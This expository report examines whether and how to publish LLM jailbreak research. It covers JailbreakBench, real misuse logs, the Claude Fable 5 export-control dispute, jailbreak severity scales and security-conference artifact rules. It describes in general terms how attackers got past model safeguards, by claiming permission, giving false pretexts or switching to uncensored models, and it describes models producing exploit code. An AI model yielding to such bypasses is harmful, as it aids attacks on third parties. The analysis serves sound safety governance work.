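AI agents can now do much of that work, as *Jailbreak Foundry* showed by using them to rebuild attacks from papers alone. The agent that plans each rebuild copies the prompt templates word for word from the paper. Withholding the code therefore holds back very little if the jailbreak is mainly a template and the paper prints it.

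The researchers acknowledge that their system can serve both good and harmful ends and may make known attacks easier to run at scale. They call for responsible release practices and have put the system's code online.

Withholding code still has some effect, especially for attacks with many supporting components. The agents also ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and these companies could train their models to refuse this kind of work or close the accounts of people who ask for it. But those were 2025 models, and more capable agents will probably need less help from the original code. To slow down an attacker who has a good coding agent, an author would have to leave out part of the method, which would also stop honest researchers from replicating the result.

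### The case for publishing every prompt

JailbreakBench is a public archive of working jailbreaks as well as a set of harmful requests. For each attack it stores the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the settings. Chao and colleagues built it because many jailbreak papers withheld their prompts or code, so other researchers couldn't repeat the results. Websites where users had collected jailbreaks had also gone offline. The archive invites researchers to submit new attacks.

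The team shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing, and gave three reasons why release would do more good than harm. The code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so people seeking to misuse the models could produce such prompts themselves. Most of the harmful information in the responses was available through search engines. Developers could also train their models on the prompts to make the models harder to jailbreak.

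Withholding finished prompts may still reduce misuse when the attack code is public, because more people can paste a prompt than can run code. An archive that accepts new attacks will also include some that had no public code.

The argument about search engines applies to the 100 requests in the archive, but someone with a jailbreak template can often put a different request into it. The risk then depends on all the information the model can provide, and models can provide more than they could in 2024. The archive's original models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

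Developers can train on prompts they receive privately, and in this case they had already received them. A public archive most helps people whom no company would brief, such as university researchers and small developers. Chao and colleagues report that within two months other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, were using the archive's prompts, judge or requests.

JailbreakBench also has some evidence that exposure leads to fixes. After the release, the success rate of the computer-generated strings on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which the team attributes to safety patches. But the companies had the prompts beforehand, so either the private report or the publication could have prompted the patches. The team also suspects that OpenAI had patched its models against an older role-play template because it was so popular. That template also failed on Llama 2,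 so it may have failed on OpenAI's models for some other reason.

Publishing everything was defensible for an archive of mostly known attacks on 2024 models, but the reasons for doing so give much less support to publishing a new universal jailbreak that still works on a leading model.

### What misusers are known to have done

The clearest evidence that people misusing AI use public jailbreaks comes from Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which describes attempts to jailbreak the company's Gemini model as basic and based on publicly available prompts. According to Computer Weekly, Google saw only a "handful" of these attempts and considered them low-effort. In one, a hacking group of the kind that governments often sponsor copied public prompts into Gemini. So some capable attackers try jailbreaks they find online, at least when doing so takes almost no effort.

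Later reports from Google describe other routes. In November 2025, it described attackers who gave the model a false pretext for their requests. In February 2026, it reported on an underground market in jailbroken models. The seller of one service, Xanthorox, claimed that it ran on its own model, but it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers didn't need to know any jailbreaks because the seller had already jailbroken the models. A single published attack could reach many people through such a service, though the seller could equally well use a private one.

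The most detailed look at individual misusers comes from their own prompt logs. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes logs that Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected from attackers' machines. The group found no sophisticated tricks for getting past safeguards. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which complied. Another model objected to helping someone who was running attacks to knock websites offline, but only after the tools were finished.

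What the attackers achieved depended heavily on their skill. Novices got programs that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built complex tools. Both groups seem to have gotten past the safeguards easily. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the attackers mostly used closed models and had exposed their logs by accident. More careful attackers would be less likely to appear in such a collection, and they may behave differently.

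Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Even if the Boko Haram report is accurate, it doesn't establish whether the group got its techniques from researchers, from forums or from its own experiments.

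### How weak the causal evidence is

None of these findings shows that publishing an attack caused harm that withholding it would have prevented. To show that, someone would have to trace a misuser's prompt to a publication and make a good case that the misuser would have failed without it. Judging by the Talos logs, many misusers would probably have succeeded anyway, by claiming permission or changing models.

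The available data on AI misuse were not gathered to show whether withholding attack details reduces it. Bengio and colleagues say that there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted crime is, and that AI companies' own analyses provide evidence that AI is used in cyberattacks. Companies can report only what they detect, and they choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones and warns that they aren't typical. It tries to measure uplift, meaning how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation compared with what the same attacker could do without AI. Measuring the effect of withholding details would require comparing attackers who could read about a jailbreak with attackers who couldn't.

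The attacks in the logs are simple, which may mean that misusers don't need research papers and that publishing does little harm. It may also mean that withholding works, and misusers rely on crude methods because researchers have kept the best ones private. If developers train their models to stop accepting a bare claim of permission, published jailbreaks will become more useful to misusers who don't need them now. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, already describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to teams of AI agents that work on their own.

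Developers of closed models are best placed to improve the evidence because they can search their own records. When a paper prints a distinctive prompt, a developer could count how often that prompt appeared before and after publication and how many of its users were trying to do harm, and check whether those users had already got past the safeguards another way.

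## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

No agreed authority decides how serious a jailbreak is. Developers grade reports about their own models, governments make their own judgments, and the two had no common scale until the summer of 2026. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that the company considered minor. The report behind the dispute is unpublished, so outsiders can't check which side was right.

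### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

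Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon. By that account, Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

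On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 the government approved access for a set of US organizations, probably because Anthropic could control who used the model. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

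Officials knew of Amazon's report when the government acted, but it isn't clear whether they had read it. CNAS quotes Anthropic as saying that only "verbal evidence" supported the claim, so the company may not have seen the report by then. After the order, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. By June 30 Anthropic and the government had both examined it, but the public had only their descriptions.

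### The government's reasons

According to CNAS, the administration's public explanation was that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. CNAS also reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic's account does not mention being asked to do either. If Anthropic had only a verbal description of the jailbreak at that stage, it would have struggled to fix it quickly, but it could still have disabled access to the model.

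Officials had good reason to take the report seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. They had just learned of the bypass and couldn't be sure how many of the safeguards it removed. If they had waited for a full assessment, a possible tool for cyberattacks would have stayed online.

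But the US government had not reacted this way to every powerful jailbreak. CNAS notes that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The US did not impose export controls on that model. Treating the two cases differently may have been reasonable, since Mythos 5 is better at hacking and British government testers are unlikely to leak what they find. But people outside the government can't tell whether officials weighed these differences, because there is no published standard.

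Amazon's researchers found the bypass, but the company also belongs to Project Glasswing and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. After the order, Amazon helped review the report, and it later joined the effort to write a common severity scale. It could have thought the bypass was worth reporting without believing that it justified shutting down the model.

### Anthropic's defense

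Anthropic is a party to the dispute and had a strong commercial interest in getting its models back online. Its main defense is a test of whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

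If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The export controls would also have done little to keep the capability from foreign nationals, who could use Kimi K2.7 instead.

Anthropic doesn't describe the test's prompts, the number of tries or how much help the weaker models got. Finding a flaw is much easier when you already know roughly where it is, so a model that succeeds with hints might fail without them. The test also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same prompting technique might have led Fable 5 to others that weaker models would miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but checking that would require the report and the test records.

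Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by how far they get past its classifiers. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, and described what Amazon had obtained as routine defensive work.

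The exploit code fits that description less well than the rest. Anthropic later published a list of what its classifiers should block, which classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", meaning work that security professionals do every day but that has a high potential for harm. It classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. So Amazon's researchers may have got past a safeguard that Anthropic considered important, even if other models could produce the same code. Whether that makes the jailbreak serious depends on whether seriousness means the failure of a safeguard or the harm that the failure allows.

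Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding requests more often. The system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. By the company's own reasoning, the fix may therefore have done little to hinder attackers.

### What outsiders have said

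The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That would be significant support, because the Commerce Department imposed the controls, but the report comes from Anthropic. The researchers were also judging the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong overall and still have a serious weakness.

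*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't attribute that finding to CAISI. Errors like this spread easily when most commentators have to rely on a summary by one of the parties.

According to Resilient Cyber, Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of Amazon's report. The newsletter cites her in support of Anthropic's view that the bypass involved routine defensive work, but doesn't give her reasoning. An independent review is more useful here than another summary from Anthropic or the government, but a partial one can't rule out something more serious in the rest of the report.

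### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its levels run from CJS-0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

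Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do the same with existing tools | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
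| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much someone needs to know about prompting AI models to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak could produce excellent attack code but take an expert in language models days to operate. Another could work immediately for anyone but produce code of little use.

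An attack's success rate is a weak measure of severity on this scale. It mostly affects ease of weaponization, since an attack that needs hundreds of tries takes more effort. Unreliable output also reduces capability gain. If a model reports fifty vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs enough expertise to identify those two.

Writing the four scores as G, B, W and D, in the order of the table, the rules are:

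- If G = 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops.
- If G > 0, the sum G + B + W + D determines a provisional level.
- The final level can be higher than the provisional level but never lower.

The scale needs the first rule because the scores are added together. A jailbreak that made a model recite a public hacking tutorial might work on many topics, on the first try, with a prompt that anyone can find online. It would score high for breadth, weaponization and discoverability, and its total could be high enough to rate it a serious threat even though attackers had gained nothing.

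Under the last rule, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it if they think the scores understate the risk, for example because no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak can be combined with another. They can also raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

The floor stops a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but the developer can still give low scores in the first place. The capability gain score matters most, because a zero there ends the assessment regardless of the other scores. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 was in effect an argument that the capability gain was zero, or close to it. The principle is sensible, but Anthropic proposed it just after relying on it to defend its own product.

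### The same behavior on different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Log4Shell is a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a logging program that a great many other programs use.

Under the example's assumptions, no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have entered a huge number of undefended computers. If the technique worked on that flaw alone, it would have scored 0 for breadth. Assessors could still have raised the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is a listed reason to do so.

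Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a model that finds it gives an attacker no advantage. G is therefore 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A severity level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly notes in a February 2026 report on cyber risk that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice. The level can also rise if a developer releases a more capable model and an old jailbreak still works on it, because the jailbreak may then unblock something that no other tool can do.

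Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools can miss harm when those tools are also AI models. Suppose one company releases a model that will help anyone write a certain kind of attack. A jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model then has no capability gain, because attackers can use the first model. That score is correct for the single jailbreak. But if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them, and no score reflects the models' combined harm.

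### How publication changes the score

Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity on Anthropic's scale. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, and a public one gets the full score, which can be written D_max. If nothing else changes, publication raises the total from

G + B + W

to

G + B + W + D_max

The level also rises if the first total was close enough to the next level. Publishing working code could raise the total further, since people would need less effort to turn the technique into an attack.

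A severity score that rises when a jailbreak becomes public is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, because more people can then use the attack. It is less useful for deciding which reports a developer should deal with first. A team that works through reports in order of severity may leave a private one until later, even though a fix does the most good before the attack becomes public. Researchers would also learn that publishing, or threatening to publish, gets a faster response. Schneier describes the same pattern in the software industry before companies took private reports seriously. A developer could avoid the problem by also scoring each private report as if the attack were already public, and using that score to decide how quickly to act.

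The discoverability axis also combines how hard a jailbreak is to find with whether the person who found it has kept it confidential. A jailbreak that any hobbyist could stumble on in an afternoon "might as well be public", so it gets the full score, but it also seems to qualify for a 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidentiality offers little protection in that case, because somebody else will probably find the same jailbreak soon.

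A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whether or not it is published. If Anthropic's test was right, the researchers who found the Fable 5 bypass could have published it without raising its severity on this scale. That is a strong argument for letting outsiders see at least part of the report. The bypass may still have been worth withholding if someone could have developed it into a more powerful one.

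### A scale for governments

CNAS proposed a different set of four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. "Universality" and "unlocks" are close to Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. "Depth", which has no counterpart among Anthropic's axes, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself. An attacker can do much more with a jailbroken agent that runs for hours than with one forbidden answer. According to CNAS, British government testers jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours of starting and for longer agent tasks within days.

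The last axis, "diffusion", measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It runs from a single sophisticated team, to moderately capable groups that share methods, to a public technique, and finally to a public prompt. This axis is more useful than Anthropic's discoverability axis to a researcher deciding how much to release, because it separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Anthropic's axis gives the full score once the technique is public, whether a paper describes the method or prints a prompt ready to paste.

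CNAS also wants the government to make the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. The government would then choose a response based on that severity, from asking for a fix to restricting access by verified identity or cutting off the public. This would have helped in June by giving officials their own comparison with weaker models before they decided on export controls.

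The proposal would also have the agencies authorize public disclosure. CNAS doesn't say whether independent researchers would need the agencies' permission to publish. If they would, control over what the public learns would pass from the developer to the government. Officials have their own reasons for secrecy, and may be slow to release a finding that makes an earlier decision look mistaken.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

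Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The nonprofit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams runs CVSS, and the current version is 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. Software companies, security teams and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades to tell one another how serious a flaw is.

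Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS works well as a common language but is a poor way to decide what to fix. The basic CVSS score describes how severe a flaw could be in theory, but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. The newsletter cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government nevertheless based its repair deadlines on these scores for years, before replacing the scores with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

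Log4Shell got the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the flaw hasn't changed. On Anthropic's scale, the score for a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell has fallen to zero, because the scale measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. This approach avoids one of CVSS's weaknesses, but its scores go out of date.

Neither score estimates how likely an attack is. For software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 pieces of information about it. Resilient Cyber reports that organizations using the system can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work. The system's developers can compare their predictions with records of real attacks. Comparable public records don't exist for jailbreaks, so nobody can yet test whether a CJS-3 jailbreak leads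 to more harm than a CJS-2, let alone several times more.

How serious a jailbreak is also depends on where the model is used. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live computer systems. The same technique may work on both, but it could do far more damage through the agent. Anthropic's scale gives the technique a single rating, so each organization would have to work out what that rating means for its own systems. Most organizations never adjusted their CVSS scores in this way, and the newsletter expects the same to happen with jailbreaks.

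Tying serious consequences to a single score is also risky. A high score for a software flaw meant a deadline for a repair, but a high score for a jailbreak could lead a government to take a widely used model offline. That gives the developer much more reason to keep the score low and a competitor more reason to push it up.

### Who should run the scale?

Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade jailbreaks of their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers often contest the severity of the jailbreaks researchers send them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber predicts that a scale owned by developers will face the same doubts as a scoring system run by software vendors. It favors an independent body with members from many organizations, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System,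 which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* for the technology site Tom's Hardware. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members had already signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

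A rating system from an industry body has some advantages over one from a single company. Competitors are less likely to accept rules that favor one developer's products, and they can test a reported jailbreak on one another's models to measure its capability gain. But they all benefit from keeping official ratings low, since a severe rating for one company could bring regulation for all of them. An industry scale is also still open to the objection that the companies being assessed write the rules.

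Who assigns the scores may matter more than the choice of axes. All of these proposals give weight to what a jailbreak lets attackers do, and two careful teams with the same evidence would probably agree on most cases. The Fable 5 dispute lacked an assessor with no stake in the outcome who could read Amazon's whole report, repeat the comparison with weaker models and publish the conclusion without releasing the prompts.

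## What do security conferences require, and what do their badges certify?

The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading computer security conferences, rejects papers unless their authors share their artifacts or convince reviewers they have a good reason not to. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy only encourages sharing. A badge means that a committee found the artifacts online, got them to run, or used them to obtain the main results. It doesn't mean that the results measure the right thing or that the artifacts are safe to publish.

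### How a committee evaluates artifacts

Peer reviewers judge the paper, and a separate committee of volunteers examines the code and data behind it. At most conferences the committee starts work only after acceptance, so it has no influence on which papers get in. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) counts this among the system's weaknesses. USENIX Security is different, because authors can lose their acceptance if the committee can't find their artifacts. USENIX, the association that runs the conference, set this schedule for the first of its two 2026 submission rounds:

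1. Authors submitted their papers by August 26, 2025, with anonymous links to the artifacts for the peer reviewers to use.
2. USENIX announced its decisions on December 4. Most authors of accepted papers then had a week to put their artifacts in a permanent archive such as Zenodo. A GitHub page didn't count.
3. The committee checked that each archive held everything the authors had promised and matched what they had submitted in August. Authors got the answer on January 13, 2026, two days before final papers were due.
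4. Authors who wanted further badges applied by January 29. From February 6 to March 4, the committee ran the artifacts and worked through problems with the authors.

At least two committee members review each artifact. They know who the authors are but stay anonymous themselves. Members must treat the artifact as confidential and may not keep any part of it afterwards. For the optional stage, USENIX's *Submission instructions* require an appendix that links each of the paper's main claims to the experiment that supports it. Authors must also flag any artifact that is destructive by design, so members can take precautions before running it.

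The three badges, as USENIX's *Badges* defines them, cover different things:

| Badge | What the committee confirms | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifacts that the authors promised are public and in a permanent archive | Whether they work, and whether they are correct or documented |
| Artifacts Functional | The artifacts include the key components and documentation, and they run | Whether they give the numbers in the paper |
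| Results Reproduced | The committee obtained the main results with the authors' artifacts, within an allowed tolerance | Whether another team could get the results with its own artifacts |

"Reproduced" has the ACM's current meaning here. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* explains that the Functional badge shows that the code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

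Even the Results Reproduced badge would leave most doubts about attack success rates unresolved, because the committee normally runs the artifacts with the authors' own judge, requests and number of tries.

The review schedule makes the badge harder to earn for an attack on a closed model. At USENIX, the committee starts running the code more than five months after submission, and the conference expects authors to have reported the flaw to the developer by then. If the developer has fixed it, an attack that worked in August will fail in February. The committee could rescore the responses that the authors saved, but this would check only their count of successful attacks, not whether the model gave those responses.

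Committees don't routinely check whether an artifact could do harm. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) examined 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. Automated tools flagged 132,431 possible security weaknesses, and 44.8% of the findings that the researchers reviewed were relevant in practice. One artifact, a program for identifying software versions, was safe in its original experiment but could have let an attacker run commands if someone had reused it in an online service. The study concerns insecure code that endangers the people who run it, rather than attack code that someone could misuse, but the three badges cover neither kind of harm. The artifacts do reach people, as the Zenodo records in the study averaged 1,283 downloads, though committee members may have made some of them.

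### USENIX Security's rules on sharing and ethics

USENIX Security introduced its open-science policy in 2025. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their artifacts, and those who don't comply face immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. In 2026 the conference moved the deadline earlier, requiring authors to share artifacts when they submitted the paper.

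Checking a second time after acceptance is sensible, because links made for anonymous review often expire. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) looked for the artifacts of 104 papers on using AI to confirm software vulnerabilities and could reach those of 59. Two more were available on an anonymous hosting service at the first check but had expired by the time the researchers tried to download them.

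Authors can ask not to share an artifact. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for 2026 lists several acceptable reasons, including "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". The call for artifacts gives another example, zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker hasn't fixed. Authors must justify the request in the submission. If the reviewers don't accept the justification, the authors have to share the artifact or the paper won't be published.

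An exception covers only the material that needs it. A jailbreak paper might withhold its prompts, but the authors would still have to publish the code that counts successes unless it was dangerous too. USENIX recommends putting sensitive files in a restricted Zenodo record, which is permanent but lets the authors decide who can open it. Authors who restrict harmless files can lose their paper's acceptance.

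The phrase "before defenses are deployed" suits a closed model but is hard to apply to an open-weight one, because the developer can't patch existing copies. Under the call, reviewers could conclude either that the exception lasts forever or that waiting is pointless and the authors should publish at once.

Every paper also needs an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors have to consider everyone the research or its publication could affect, describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them, and explain why they decided to publish. The chairs can reject a paper without review if this appendix is missing or inadequate. Approval from a university ethics board isn't enough, because such boards may not understand security research.

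Following precedent isn't enough either. USENIX warns that an action whose benefits once outweighed its harms may no longer be justified after the technology changes. Researchers therefore couldn't defend publishing new jailbreak prompts just by pointing out that JailbreakBench published prompts in 2024. USENIX also accepts in its guidelines that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

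USENIX expects authors who discover a vulnerability to tell the responsible company immediately and to justify any delay, partly because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Authors can also ask USENIX to withhold the paper until the conference opens. For a paper from the first 2026 round, that meant a wait of almost seven months after the final version was due, which gives a developer more time but also keeps the result from other researchers.

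### What other conferences ask

Artifact evaluation is entirely optional at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P). The conference "strongly encouraged" authors with accepted 2026 papers to share their artifacts, but those who declined lost only the chance of a badge. The badges mean much the same as those at USENIX Security.

According to IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process*, an experiment should take no more than a day and normally has to run on public research computers. Researchers whose experiments take longer can submit a smaller version if they explain why it still supports their claims. If a jailbreak paper allows hundreds of tries at each request, a version with fewer tries could well give a much lower success rate than the paper reports.

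ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) requires every paper to have an open-science appendix. In its 2026 template, CCS tells authors to list each artifact needed to evaluate the main contributions, explain how reviewers can get it, and justify withholding anything they can't share. One acceptable reason is the risk of releasing an adversarial method prematurely. CCS encourages authors who withhold material to provide "partial, synthetic, or redacted artifacts" instead. It requires an ethics section only for papers that raise ethical concerns, and refers authors to USENIX's ethics policy for guidance.

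The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) also awards Available, Functional and Reproduced badges. In 2026 its committee gave out 112 Available, 97 Functional and 70 Reproduced badges, according to secartifacts, a site that publishes evaluation results. NDSS evaluated 114 artifacts that year, three times the 38 it evaluated in 2024, according to ReproDB's *Security Conferences*.

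Many jailbreak papers go instead to AI conferences, which have looser code requirements. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors fill in a checklist. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), a paper on jailbreaking models by retraining them, reprints some of the checklist's guidelines. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code and data but accepts "No" as an answer. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for leaving out code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

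The checklist has a separate question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Two jailbreak papers with this kind of checklist made different choices. *Attack via Overfitting* published its source code online. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) proposes giving its code only to researchers and leaving out harmful datasets and ready-to-run attack scripts. A "Yes" shows that the authors described some safeguards, but readers have to look at the paper to find out how strong they are.

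Documentation at AI conferences has improved without a mandate like USENIX Security's. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Estimated reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and five times as many papers both shared code and used open datasets. The researchers estimated reproducibility from how well the papers document their work, without running the code.

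### Has mandatory sharing worked?

Artifact evaluation at USENIX Security grew enormously when sharing became mandatory. ReproDB's *USENIX Security* page, part of a project that collects evaluation results from 13 conferences, gives these numbers:

| Year | Artifacts evaluated | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 140 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |

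More papers earned the higher badges in 2025 than before, but they were a smaller share of the total. The share of evaluated artifacts with a Results Reproduced badge fell from 70% to 38%. The new mandate probably caused this drop, rather than a decline in the quality of artifacts. Before 2025, authors volunteered for evaluation, and those with tidy, working code had the most reason to do so. The mandate brought in everyone else and only required them to earn the Available badge.

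ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* concludes from such figures that mandates are the strongest way to increase participation. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) report weaker evidence that policies increase sharing. They built a program to find artifact links in close to 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over those years, but further increases did not consistently follow recent policy changes. The policies did coincide with a clear move to more stable hosting services.

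The two findings are compatible because ReproDB counts artifacts that went through evaluation, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count links in papers. An author who already had code on GitHub before the mandate would now put it on Zenodo and submit it to the committee, which would raise ReproDB's count without increasing the number of papers that share artifacts. A permanent copy is still worth having, but a mandate may produce fewer newly shared artifacts than the evaluation numbers suggest.

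There is less evidence that committees make artifacts work better. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four smaller conferences, two of which had introduced committees in 2017. Of these papers, 579 (29%) had artifacts. The team usually gave each artifact an hour, or up to ten hours if it involved training a model or installing large packages, and got 35% of the artifacts to run. They reproduced results to within 10% of the published figures for 3.9% of all the papers.

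The two conferences with committees had quite different results. At ACM WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, artifacts did about as well as at the conferences without committees. At the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), over 90% of artifacts went through evaluation and 40% ran. Artifacts that ACSAC's committee had evaluated were also more likely to run, though authors with better code may have been more willing to submit it.

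An earlier study by Olszewski and others covered about 750 machine-learning papers at the four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers included artifacts, and 44% of those artifacts worked, so under 18% of the papers had working artifacts. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites the study as evidence that committees brought no statistically significant improvement. This is weak evidence against committees because only one of the four conferences had a committee during the study period, and only from 2020.

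### Do artifacts with a "reproduced" badge keep working?

Many artifacts with the highest badge are hard for anyone but their creators to use. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 of them from ACSAC and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS). Some were from 2020 and the rest from a recent year. The researchers acted like outsiders who had found each paper and wanted to build on it. They followed the published instructions, and when something broke, they searched the web and asked AI tools. They didn't contact the authors, and they usually stopped after an hour.

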